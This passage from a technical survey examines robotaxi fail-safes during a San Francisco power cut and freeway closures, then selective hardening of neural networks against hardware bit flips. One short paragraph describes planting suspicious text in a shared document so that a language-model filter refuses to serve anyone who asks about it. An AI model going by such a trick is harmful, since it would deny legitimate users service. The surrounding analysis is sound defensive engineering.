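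In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reports that requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to move it after the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

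The design relied on cars needing help at different times. The power cut was a common cause that made hundreds of them need it at once. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country. If all 70 were free to help the 829 cars, and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. If each car drove for ten minutes between requests, the fleet would send about 80 a minute, and hardly any car would have to queue. If each drove for only two minutes between requests, the workers couldn't keep up, and a car would stand still for about four minutes each time it asked for help. The queue starts to build when cars drive for less than about five and a half minutes between requests, so a service can seem to have plenty of spare capacity until shortly before it fails.

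Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Suspending rides didn't clear the streets, because the cars still had to reach a place to park. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. That is hard to arrange when remote workers deal with each car separately.

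One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The power cut also affected Waymo's own facilities and, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, mobile phone networks. The same event can therefore increase the need for remote help and make that help harder to provide.

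Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, and a Waymo manager said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). This shortens the queue by removing a human check, so more depends on the car's own decisions. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, which suggests that these decisions are usually good, but the company's figure doesn't separate out the crossings that a person had confirmed.

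### Closed freeway lanes

On the freeways, the cars did not respond safely early enough. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Fallbacks such as slowing down or changing route help only if something triggers them, and the closure and the police vehicles should have done so.

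Stopping as soon as the car cannot interpret the scene would be a poor remedy at freeway speed. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 135 metres to stop from 30 m/s, but only 29 metres from 11 m/s, a typical city speed. A stationary car is therefore much more dangerous in a freeway lane than in a city street, and inside a closure there may be workers on the road. The car has to detect the closure early enough to stay out of it.

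California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem and later resumed them. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city but kept driving on ordinary streets, which is gradual degradation across a whole fleet. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo also recalled 4,488 cars but did not yet have a final fix.

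To return, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. The company says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 82% figure covers all its driverless miles, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations such as lane closures.

### Turning a fail-safe against its owner

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could disable a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed where it was until someone took the cone off. The activists were protesting against plans to let Cruise and Waymo expand their services.

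Anyone who can trigger a fail-safe can stop the service, often with little effort. If a protester needs ten seconds to place a cone on a car, and a worker needs 20 minutes to reach the car and remove it, one protester can in theory keep 120 workers busy. The GPUThor memory attack exploits a similar response, in which every program on a graphics card stops whenever the card detects an error it can't repair.

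False alarms in language-model filters can block legitimate users in the same way. If a filter stops any exchange that contains suspicious text, an attacker can put such text in a shared document, and the model may then refuse to summarise it for anyone. The harm is greater if the operator also suspends the accounts of users who asked.

Making the trigger less sensitive is also dangerous. In the Cruise crash, the pedestrian was on the bonnet before she fell under the wheel, so a car that ignored objects there might drive off with a person on it. If operators learn to dismiss alarms, an attacker can also set off false ones until nobody responds to a real one. Making each false alarm less disruptive is usually better. A remote worker could look through the camera, see that the object is a cone and let the car creep to the kerb. A language-model service could withhold one answer without closing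 the account.

### Choosing and testing safe states

A single safe state would not have been enough in these cases. A robotaxi might instead have a ranked list for each situation:

| Situation | First choice | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| One of several cameras fails | Drive slowly to the depot | Park at the roadside |
| Nobody answers a request at a dark light | Treat the light as a four-way stop | Turn off and park |
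| A fault on a freeway | Leave at the next exit | Stop on the shoulder |
| A collision that may involve a person | Stay still and call for help | Move only after a person has checked around and under the car |

Every choice depends on information that may be wrong, such as whether the road has a shoulder, so the last resort should rely on as little information as possible.

Designers also have to consider what happens if every unit stops at once. Germany once required many solar installations to disconnect when the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. Disconnecting one rooftop installation was safe, but as solar power grew, the rule could have cut off far more than the three gigawatts of generation that the European grid was designed to lose suddenly. The authorities had owners change the settings so that installations would disconnect at different frequencies.

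Robotaxis can't take turns in quite the same way, because a car that can't find a safe way forward shouldn't drive on just because too many others have stopped. The limit has to apply earlier, to the number of cars one event can affect. An operator can stop sending cars into an area when the first few get stuck. A regulator can limit the size of the fleet, as California did with Cruise in August 2023 after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine.

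A fallback that is rarely used can also break without anyone noticing. If it fails at a constant rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of T, the chance that it is broken when needed is about λT/2, as long as λT is small. A fallback that fails once in ten years on average has a 5% chance of being broken if the tests are yearly, and 0.4% if they are monthly.

A test has to resemble the emergency. A trial with one car at an unlit traffic light would have missed the queue that formed when hundreds of requests reached remote staff at once. An earlier warning came in June 2025, when San Francisco's dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response. SFMTA now wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test them in exercises with the city, including some on the road.

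## Selective hardening: spending a limited budget where faults do most harm

Duplicate computers, fallback controllers and emergency exercises all take resources, and an edge device rarely has enough to protect every part fully. Selective hardening therefore protects only the components where protection prevents the most harm for the resources it uses. *FT-Pilot* (2026), which describes a method for automatically adding protection to circuit designs, gives the usual reason: some registers (small memory cells inside a processor) matter far more to a system's reliability than others.

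### The choice as a knapsack problem

A component's criticality is the expected harm from its faults, found by multiplying how often they occur, the fraction that cause a failure, and how bad each failure is. Suppose one layer of a network suffers ten faults a year across a fleet of robots, 2% of them cause a failure, and each failure does 1,000 units of harm. Its criticality is 10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 200 a year. Another layer suffers only one fault a year, but half of its faults cause the same kind of failure, so its criticality is 500 a year. These frequencies describe accidental faults, and an attacker who chooses where to cause faults can change them.

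Let hᵢ be the expected harm that protecting component i would remove, and let cᵢ, mᵢ and eᵢ be the extra compute, memory and energy it would take. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the designer protects the component and 0 otherwise. The task is to maximise

Σ hᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ C, Σ mᵢxᵢ ≤ M and Σ eᵢxᵢ ≤ E,

where C, M and E are the limits for the whole device. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, because it resembles packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

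Suppose a network has four layers and compute is the only limit. Running a layer twice and comparing the results catches all its errors, and adds as much compute as the layer already uses:

| Layer | Share of compute | Share of fault-related failures | Failures covered per 1% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |

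Duplicating the first two layers takes 20% more compute and covers 70% of the failures. Duplicating the third layer takes another 30% and covers another 20% of the failures. Covering the last 10% takes another 50% more compute.

Whether a 70% reduction in failures is enough depends on the requirement. If the unprotected network fails 40 times per billion hours and the limit is fewer than ten, duplicating two layers leaves 12 failures, which is too many. Duplicating the third layer as well leaves four, so the acceptable design with the least overhead adds 50%.

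### When ranking picks the wrong set

A simple way to choose what to protect is to rank the components by benefit per unit of budget and work down the list until the budget runs out. This can miss the best set when protecting a single component uses a large share of the budget. Suppose the budget is 10% of compute. Protecting component A uses 6% and covers 30% of failures, while protecting B or C uses 5% each and covers 22% each. A has the best ratio, but choosing it leaves too little compute for B or C. Protecting B and C instead would use the whole budget and cover 44% of failures.

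Choosing components in order of benefit per unit of budget loses at most the benefit of the first component that doesn't fit, compared with the best possible selection. This ranking is almost perfect when the components are millions of single weights, because each contributes so little, but it can go badly wrong with a handful of layers. It can also fail when there are several limits, because the components with the most benefit per unit of compute may use up the memory.

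The benefits of protecting different units can also overlap. *Silent Blindness* (2026) studies small circuits that detect malicious software, where a protected unit might be a comparator and the register that holds its threshold. Each unit covers several places where a fault can occur, so the designer needs to find the set of units that together cover the most harm. If unit A covers 60% of failures and unit B covers 55%, but 50% are the same failures, together they cover only 65%. Pairing A with a unit that covers a different 20% would be better, because together they would cover 80%.

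The designer may also have several protections to choose from for each component. Lojda, Podivinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Design of Reliable Systems Based on the Multiple-choice Knapsack Problem*, treat this as a knapsack problem in which at most one option can be chosen per component. In the four-layer example, suppose a checksum takes a tenth as much compute as duplication and catches 80% of a layer's harmful errors. Duplicating layer 1 and using checksums on the other three adds 14.5% to compute and covers 88% of failures. That is better than duplicating two layers, which adds 20%, so the choice of protection can matter as much as the choice of layers.

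In real networks, selective hardening doesn't always give so much protection for so little overhead. In *Selective Hardening of CNNs based on Layer Vulnerability Estimation*, Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues studied a small network that works out a steering angle from a camera image. They counted an angle as usable if it was within five degrees of the correct one. Most of the network's computation is in convolutions, which slide small grids of weights across the image. The last column below is based on their assumption that faults strike each layer in proportion to its running time.

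| Layer | Running time | Wrong results that make the output unusable | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 76.3 ms | 19% | 25% |
| Convolution 2 | 81.2 ms | 26% | 36% |
| Convolution 3 | 85.2 ms | 27% | 39% |
| Bias addition 1 | 0.16 ms | 5% | 0.01% |
| Bias addition 2 | 0.15 ms | 92% | About 0.25% |

The last layer is by far the most fragile, but it runs so briefly that faults rarely hit it. Protecting it is worthwhile because it adds almost no running time, although it barely reduces the total number of failures. Covering the 39% of failures that start in the third convolution adds 35% to the running time.

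Bolchini and colleagues found that ranking layers by fragility alone, without dividing by the time that protecting them adds, gave sets of layers to protect that were the best available or very close to it. This is probably because a layer that runs twice as long suffers twice as many faults and also takes twice as long to duplicate, so the running time cancels out. The main exception is the time needed to compare the two results, which for the first bias addition is 0.39 ms, more than twice as long as the layer itself takes. Ranking took about a second and searching for good combinations took almost a minute, so there is little reason to skip the search for networks this small.

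### What to protect: from single bits to moments in time

The components in the knapsack can be of very different sizes:

| Unit | Example of protection | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bit | An error-correcting code for only the leading bits of each weight | Doesn't catch errors in computation |
| Weight | Extra copies of the most important weights | The device must store their positions |
| Neuron | Three computations of one output value, and a vote | One hardware fault can hit many neurons |
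| Layer | Two runs and a comparison | Also protects many values that hardly matter |
| Operation | Computing only an attention layer's queries and keys twice | Errors elsewhere get through |
| Moment | A second run only for inputs that are easy to misclassify | The device must recognise those inputs quickly |

Recording which bits are protected takes little storage if many weights share the same rule. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) gives each layer a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which bit positions get an error-correcting code. For 8-bit weights, the mask 11000000 protects the top two bits of every weight in the layer, and the device stores only eight mask bits per layer.

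Choosing single weights to protect is more precise, but takes more memory per weight. *Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps two extra copies of selected weights in image networks and restores a damaged weight by majority vote. The system stores the copies as a list of positions and values, which took 2.0 to 2.5 gigabytes when it covered every weight, compared with about 0.22 to 0.25 gigabytes for plain copies. A list covering 10% of the weights took about as much memory as plain copies of all of them, so picking individual weights saves memory only if the designer protects fewer than about one in ten. However, the plain copies took far longer to check in these tests.

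A network can include extra copies of its neurons without running slower. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks*, triple the most important neurons and delete an equal number of the least important ones, which offsets most or all of the extra computation. They also point out that one physical circuit usually computes many neurons in turn, so a permanent fault in that circuit can damage both protected and unprotected neurons, and even all three copies of the same neuron.

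The need for protection can also vary with the input. If a network scores an image 0.51 for "pedestrian" and 0.49 for "empty road", a small error could reverse the answer, but the same error wouldn't change the answer for an image scored 0.99 to 0.01. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a small additional network to predict which inputs and parts of the main network are vulnerable. They report that adjusting protection to these predictions cut the extra computation by 42% on average.

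### Measuring criticality by fault injection

Fault injection measures how often a fault causes a failure. The tester runs the network normally and records its output, then flips one bit, runs the network again and checks whether the output has changed. Repeating this for randomly chosen bits gives an estimated failure rate.

The number of trials needed to get within a margin e of the true rate is

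n = z²p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the true failure rate and z depends on the confidence level. Since p is unknown, testers usually assume 0.5, which gives the largest n. For 99% confidence, z is 2.576, so a margin of one percentage point takes 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 16,600 trials. The size of the network hardly matters, just as an opinion poll needs about as many people in a large country as in a small one. Many studies use 1,000 trials, which gives a margin of about three points at 95% confidence.

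A margin of error of one percentage point is of little use if the failure rate is itself about 1%. Measuring a 1% rate to within a tenth of a point takes about 66,000 trials. Selective hardening also needs separate rates for different parts of the model. The image network VGG19 has 16 convolutional layers with 32-bit weights, so estimating a rate for every bit position in every layer, at 16,600 trials per rate, would take about 8.5 million trials.

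*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by accounting for the value that the fault corrupts. Flipping the leading exponent bit makes a typical weight enormous, but it turns 0 into only 2, which may not affect the network's output. When random trials ignore these differences, many of them test flips whose effect is easy to predict.

TreeFI therefore sorts the values in each layer into ranges where a given bit flip has a similar effect on each value. It runs more trials in ranges that are common and have uncertain outcomes, then averages the failure rates, weighting each range by how often it occurs. If 90% of the values lie in a range with a 60% failure rate and 10% in one with a 5% rate, the overall rate is 54.5%.

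On a small image network, the method needed 34,934 trials and 28 minutes on an H100, compared with 740,354 trials and more than seven hours for an earlier method. The network was small enough for Bires and colleagues to check the estimates by injecting every possible fault in their test, and the estimates stayed within the one-point margin. They don't claim that single flips are realistic. The margin covers only sampling error, so a precise estimate can still describe faults that the hardware never produces.

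Random trials also can't find the individual weights that matter most, because nearly all the trials hit other weights. Schmedding and colleagues ran over 26,000 experiments, which took more than six years of machine time, or about two hours each. VGG19 has 640 million weight bits in its convolutional layers, so testing every bit at that rate would take almost 150,000 years of machine time.

### Estimating criticality from gradients

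Aspis avoids testing each weight by using the Taylor criterion, which other researchers developed to decide which parts of a network to remove. A weight's gradient g shows how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in the weight. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so it should change the network's error by about −gw. The importance score is the square of this estimate:

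I = (gw)².

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.0001. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.0009, nine times as much, even though the weight is a fiftieth of the size. One backward pass through the network, as in training, gives the gradients of all the weights, so the method takes far less time than testing each weight separately.

Schmedding and colleagues compared the score with random choice and with choosing the largest weights. In each trial they flipped two random bits of a weight, because standard error correction would repair a single flip. The table shows how many of the chosen weights turned out to be critical, meaning that the fault made the network misclassify almost everything:

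| Network | 1,000 random weights | 100 largest weights | 500 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 5.3% | 1% | 98% |
| Inception v3 | 2.7% | 12% | 65.4% |
| ResNet50 | 2.0% | 4% | 71.4% |

The score is clearly much better than weight size at finding critical weights, but the test shows only that most of the top 500 are critical. It doesn't show that the score finds most of the critical weights. If 2% of ResNet50's 23 million weights are critical, there are about 470,000 of them, and the test covered roughly a thousandth of that number.

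The 98% figure is also surprisingly high. About half the time, two random flips both land in the 23 fraction bits of a 32-bit number, which changes the weight by less than a factor of two. Such a small change to one weight among 20 million seems unlikely to ruin almost every prediction. Someone should repeat the experiment and record which bits flipped before anyone relies on the exact figure.

A more general weakness is that the score estimates the effect of removing a weight, while a bit flip can make the weight enormous. The ranking may still be reasonable, because flipping the leading exponent bit multiplies every weight smaller than 1 by the same factor, 2¹²⁸, so ranking weights by gw also ranks them by the estimated damage from that flip. But the estimate assumes a small change in the weight, and that assumption doesn't hold for a factor of 2¹²⁸.

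Some methods instead score neurons by their average output, which can understate the importance of a neuron that matters for only one class of object. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to ambulances will rank low if ambulances are rare in the test images, even if missing an ambulance would be serious. Ruospo and colleagues therefore also rank neurons separately for each class and move those with high class scores up the main list.

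### Particle beams and circuit simulation

In a particle-beam test, researchers put a real chip in a stream of neutrons and count the wrong results. *Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) puts the natural error rate of a modern GPU at about one error every three to four years. In a beam a million times as intense as natural radiation, the same GPU would make an error about every two minutes. Three hours in the beam would produce about 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

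The test needs the finished chip and time at a specialised facility. It gives realistic errors, but, as Bolchini and colleagues note, the tester can't control where a particle strikes or see much of what happens inside the chip. It also covers only radiation, so it can't show how a worn or badly manufactured chip will fail.

Simulating the circuits shows exactly where each error starts, but takes much longer than flipping bits in software. Even injecting faults into a GPU's individual instructions can take minutes per trial for a neural network, according to Cavagnero and colleagues. Tung and colleagues, who simulated a GPU down to its logic gates, used more than three million hours (about 340 years) of simulator time. That was enough to run only 63 small arithmetic programs, not whole networks.

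Bolchini and colleagues combine the two approaches. They inject hardware-level faults into each type of operation once, record the patterns of wrong results, and then reproduce those patterns in software for any network. This is much faster than simulating the hardware every time, but an error in the recorded patterns affects every later estimate.

### Where harm is spread out

Selective hardening makes sense only if faults in a few components cause most of the harm and the designer can identify those components in advance. Faults in the same components must also still do the most harm after retraining and on new inputs, and the faults used in testing must resemble real ones.

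In the steering network, three convolutions caused nearly all the failures but also took nearly all the running time, so harm was not concentrated in a small part of the computation. Harm can also look more concentrated than it is. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) finds that, in language models with one-bit weights, over 70% of the critical weights lie in two types of weight matrix. But those two types contain two-thirds of all the weights, so a critical weight is only slightly more likely to be there than a randomly chosen one. The paper finds that protecting the most critical 5% to 20% of weights still helps a lot, but calls this benefit an upper limit because the critical weights are scattered and real memory can't easily protect them one by one.

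Aspis has a similar problem. Random double flips ruined ResNet50's predictions in 2.0% of trials, and protecting the top 1% of the weights reduced this to 1.2%. The reduction could hardly have been larger, because only one in a hundred random faults hits a protected weight. In another test, faults in the most important weights caused no failures, but those weights had extra copies, so the result shows that the copies work but not whether the system protects enough weights.

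Harm may be more concentrated in certain bits than in certain weights. If two random bits flip in a 32-bit number, one of them is the leading exponent bit 6.25% of the time. That is close to the 5.3% of random faults that ruined VGG19, so many of those failures may have depended on which bit flipped rather than on which weight was hit. If so, protecting that one bit in every weight would prevent more failures than protecting every bit in 1% of the weights.

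### Criticality that moves

A ranking can go out of date when developers retrain the model. Schmedding and colleagues found that ResNet50's important weights were mostly in early layers after training on CIFAR-10 and mostly in later ones after training on ImageNet. The two image collections differ greatly in image size and number of classes, so the result doesn't show how far the important weights move when developers add a few new images. Recomputing the gradient scores takes little time, and a cautious developer would do it after every retraining.

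Hardware changes too, even if the network stays the same. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that transistors switch more slowly as they age. A calculation may then finish after the next tick of the chip's clock, so the circuit passes on a wrong value. Designers usually allow for this by leaving spare time in each clock cycle, which makes the chip slower from the first day.

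Running a chip at a lower voltage saves energy but worsens the effects of ageing. In simulations at 0.6 volts, moderate ageing reduced a network's accuracy by 50%. Ageing usually takes years to cause errors, but a chip that switches from a high voltage to a low one can start making them within hours. A designer who measures fault rates on a new chip at full voltage may therefore protect the wrong parts of a battery-powered device that often runs at low voltage to save energy.

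### When the assumed faults are not the real ones

Most of these rankings assume that a fault flips one or two random bits. Tung and colleagues at Nvidia tested this assumption by forcing single wires in a simulated GPU to stay at 0 or 1. About 25,000 cases produced silent corruption, totaling 600 million wrong values. About half of those values were zeros, and 1.01% were infinities or invalid numbers. The rest were ordinary numbers with flipped bits, and fewer than 40% of these had exactly one flip. Exponent bits flipped least often, probably because the circuits that handle them are simpler.

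These shares are percentages of the wrong values, not of the faults that caused them. A fault in an arithmetic circuit usually corrupted relatively few results. A fault in the control circuits, which decide what runs where, often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks. A few control-circuit faults can therefore account for most of the wrong values.

The share of zeros may also depend on how the test was set up. Many zeros appeared because the output memory was filled with zeros at the start and a fault then stopped the calculation that would have overwritten them. In a real program, that memory might still hold results from an earlier step, so the network would receive old data, which could be harder to notice.

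Exponent bits flip least often but cause the most damage. Criticality depends on both frequency and damage, so a rare error can still be the most important. Suppose 1,000 values have flipped bits. In 900 of them, the errors are only in the fraction, and 0.1% of those errors cause a failure. In the other 100, a high exponent bit has flipped, and 30% of those errors cause a failure. The first group causes about one failure and the second causes 30, so exponent errors account for 97% of the failures but only 10% of the errors.

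Faults that set values to zero could change the ranking. If another 1,000 values become zero and 1% of them cause a failure, that adds ten failures, and exponent flips are still the bigger problem. If 5% do, zeros cause 50 failures and become the main concern. The Nvidia study doesn't establish the actual share because its tests used small arithmetic programs rather than neural networks. Zeros often occur in large groups, which probably makes them more dangerous than the same number of scattered zeros.

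The answer affects which protection to choose. A check for unusually large values catches many exponent errors but misses faulty zeros, because zeros are normal in a network. Repeating the calculation on different hardware catches both. Extra protection for the control circuits might prevent many of the zeros with a modest increase in chip area, but only the chip's manufacturer can add it.

The study covers only permanent faults, but single-bit flips can also be a poor model of memory errors. Schmedding and colleagues cite a field study of DDR4, a common type of computer memory, in which multi-bit faults were as common as single-bit ones. Tung and colleagues cite figures of 72% to 98% for the share of single-bit flips in ordinary processors, so the right assumption also depends on the type of chip.

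A particle that strikes a GPU during a calculation can corrupt more than one bit of the result. Cavagnero and colleagues drew on beam tests and circuit simulations in which one strike corrupted a block or a line of a convolution's outputs. When they injected single bit flips while training a network, the flips made no noticeable difference to the training, so a network trained that way would have learned little about coping with the larger errors.

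A designer can reduce the risk of assuming the wrong type of fault by ranking components under several types, such as single bit flips, blocks of wrong values and zeros, and first protecting those that rank high under all of them. The designer should then check the predicted benefit by injecting faults into the protected system, as *Silent Blindness* does. The test is much harder if it uses a different type of fault from those used to choose the components.

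## What selective hardening achieves on small devices and in language models

### Limits on internal values

The most damaging bit flips usually make a number enormous, so checking for out-of-range values can catch many of them. A designer runs the network on ordinary inputs and stores the range of values that each layer produces. In use, the device clips any value outside that range to the nearest limit or replaces it with zero.

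Suppose a layer normally produces 16-bit values between 0 and 12. The table shows what happens when the leading exponent bit of one value flips:

| Correct value | Value after the flip | After clipping | After replacement with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32,768 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Both methods stop the first error and miss the other two, because 6.6 and 0.0001 are normal values for this layer. Only values below 2 become enormous when this bit flips, so replacing an enormous value with zero usually gets closer to the correct value than clipping it to 12. Clipping is safer for unusual inputs, though. If a strange but valid image produces a 13, clipping changes it to 12, while the other method changes it to zero. The device also needs a separate check for NaN, an invalid number, because a test for values greater than 12 is always false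 for NaN.

*Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025) tested five techniques on five small image networks. The best balance of protection and overhead came from Adaptive Clipper and Ranger, which both limit each layer's values. Adaptive Clipper added at most 3.52% to the running time and Ranger at most 7.54%. The main result of 58.23% is hard to interpret because the abstract presents it as an advantage over the other techniques, while the introduction presents it as the largest share of cases in which the limits masked a fault.

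Range limits work much less well on networks that use 8-bit integers, as most small devices do. Designers choose the scale of these integers so that normal values fill the whole range from −128 to 127. A bit flip that turns 3 into −125 therefore produces another normal-looking value.

### Repeating the vulnerable parts

Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, in *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, developed an alternative for 8-bit image networks that repeats computation in two ways. Each filter in a convolution produces a grid of values called a feature map. Before deployment, the designer duplicates the filters whose feature maps are most vulnerable, and the device compares the two copies' outputs. The device also reruns the whole network whenever the two highest scores are close, because a small error could then change the answer.

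The gap between the two scores was a good predictor of which images were vulnerable to errors. When it was below 0.01, up to 18% of injected errors changed ResNet-50's answer, compared with an average of less than 1% across all networks and images. Rerunning only the uncertain images covered 90% of harmful errors for 17% more operations on average, while duplicating only filters took 62% more. Combining the two methods covered 99.78% for about 48% more operations. These figures are for single bit flips in computed values, assuming that something else protects the memory.

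For ResNet-50, the combination took 20.8% more operations, but running time on a Jetson Xavier, a small computer for robots, rose by only 4.6% when measured. This is partly because a GPU can do some of the extra work on circuits that would otherwise be idle, so an operation count can overstate the delay.

The two figures measure different things. The 20.8% includes the reruns, while Mahmoud and colleagues timed only the network with duplicated filters. The difference could be large, since rerunning images was enough to cover 90% of ResNet-50's harmful errors with 9% more operations. The average also doesn't show that a rerun doubles the time for a single image. A sudden change to unfamiliar scenes could trigger reruns on nearly every camera frame.

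### Layer-by-layer checks on microcontrollers

A microcontroller usually runs one instruction stream, so it has few idle circuits to do extra work. In *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications* (2023), Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues gave each type of layer the protection that needed the fewest extra instructions.

For fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output, they used a checksum based on precomputed sums of the weights. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs needs 16,384 multiplications, and the check adds only 256. In a network made mostly of such layers, the checksum cut the overhead from 136% with the earlier methods to 10.5%. Checksums can't cover the steps that follow, such as rescaling each result to eight bits, so the program runs those steps twice.

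The researchers also tried a selective version for networks that assign labels. It drops some checks on individual output values, because one wrong value seldom changes the label, but keeps the checks on settings that affect a whole layer. They simulated a small processor and flipped one bit in a randomly chosen register in each of 200,000 runs:

| Task | Wrong labels without protection | Wrong labels, full version | Wrong labels, selective version | Extra instructions, full and selective |
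|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a spoken word | 6.2% | 0.0021% | 0.0025% | 23.5%, 11.3% |
| Detecting a person in an image | 2.4% | 0.0039% | 0.0041% | 24.6%, 12.6% |
| Classifying images | 7.9% | 0.0011% | 0.0011% | 14.4%, 5.9% |

The selective version cuts the overhead by at least half and protects against wrong labels almost as well as the full version. A rate of 0.0011% is about two runs in 200,000, so chance could explain the small differences between the versions. However, the selective version lets more errors into the scores used to choose the labels. In the speech task, 1.2% of faults corrupted the scores without triggering an alarm, compared with 0.03% for the full version. That would matter if another part of the system used the scores, for example to decide when to abstain.

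Sharif and colleagues multiplied each error rate by the relative running time, because a program that runs 20% longer is exposed to 20% more particle strikes. Many comparisons leave out this correction, which makes slow protections look more effective than they are.

### Storing important bits where they are less likely to flip

Checks on computation don't prevent errors in stored weights, and many edge devices lack full error correction for their main memory. This memory stores each bit as electric charge, which leaks away, so most errors change a charged cell into an empty one. *FeatherGuard* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a circuit that rewrites the most important bits so that fewer of them need charge.

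The circuit protects the four leading exponent bits of each 32-bit weight. These bits are 0111 for every weight with a magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2, which includes most weights. FeatherGuard inverts the last three of these bits before storage, giving 0000, and inverts them again when it reads the weight. In layers with many larger weights, whose leading exponent bits are 1000, the circuit instead subtracts 1 from the four bits and then inverts the middle two, so 0111 becomes 0000 and 1000 becomes 0001.

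In some parts of the memory, charge represents 0 instead of 1. The circuit inverts all four bits there so that they still need as little charge as possible.

Lee and colleagues raised the rate of bit flips in three image networks until accuracy fell by more than 1%. With equal numbers of normal and reversed cells, FeatherGuard tolerated 1,000 to 6,667 times as many flips as unprotected memory. With only normal cells, it tolerated 1.5 to 23.3 times as many.

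The large difference comes from the leading exponent bit. This bit is 0 in most weights, and a normal cell stores 0 without charge, so the bit is already fairly safe there. A reversed cell stores 0 as charge, and when the charge leaks away, the weight becomes 2¹²⁸ times as large. A designer who could keep all the weights in normal cells would therefore get much of the benefit without FeatherGuard.

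The circuit would take up about 0.005% of a memory controller's area and need no extra storage for the weights. But only a manufacturer can add it. It also can't detect or repair a flip, so an error that charges an empty cell does as much damage as before.

### A second network that watches the scores

In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) leave the main network unchanged and train a second, very small network to recognise suspicious patterns in the main network's scores. In their introductory example, a bit flip makes a network read a handwritten 5 as a 7. A genuine 7 normally gets a very low score for "6", but here the score for "6" is among the highest, and the other scores also look more like those of a 5.

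The small network learns from examples in which a flipped bit in a weight or a bias (a constant added to a neuron's sum) changed the answer, and from examples in which the answer stayed right. On five image classifiers, it detected 91% to 95% of the wrong answers caused by one flip and increased the parameter count by only 0.3% to 1.1%.

It also raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of correct answers. Errors made up half the cases in the test but are much rarer in a working device, so almost every alarm there would be false, as with the input checks. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by reloading the weights and running the image again, which could take far longer than running the small network once.

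The false-alarm rate in practice could be even higher, because the researchers used only images that the undamaged classifier labels correctly. ResNet-50 gets about 19% of its images wrong without any fault, and the small network may flag many of those too. That could be useful to someone who wants to catch every kind of mistake, but reloading the weights won't correct mistakes that the undamaged classifier also makes.

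### Networks that repair themselves in space

In a satellite, one particle can flip several neighbouring bits. If those bits fall in the same block, a standard error-correcting code cannot repair them. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, train a network so that its weights follow smooth patterns. The device can use these patterns to find and replace damaged weights.

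As a simplified example, suppose a row of 8-bit weights is 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, and a bit flip changes the 14 to −114. The device fits a smooth curve to the row and finds that −114 lies far from it. Because the bad value distorted this curve, the device sets that value to zero, fits a second curve and replaces the value with the second curve's value at that position. The real method builds its curves from 32 fixed waves, which the device can recompute instead of storing.

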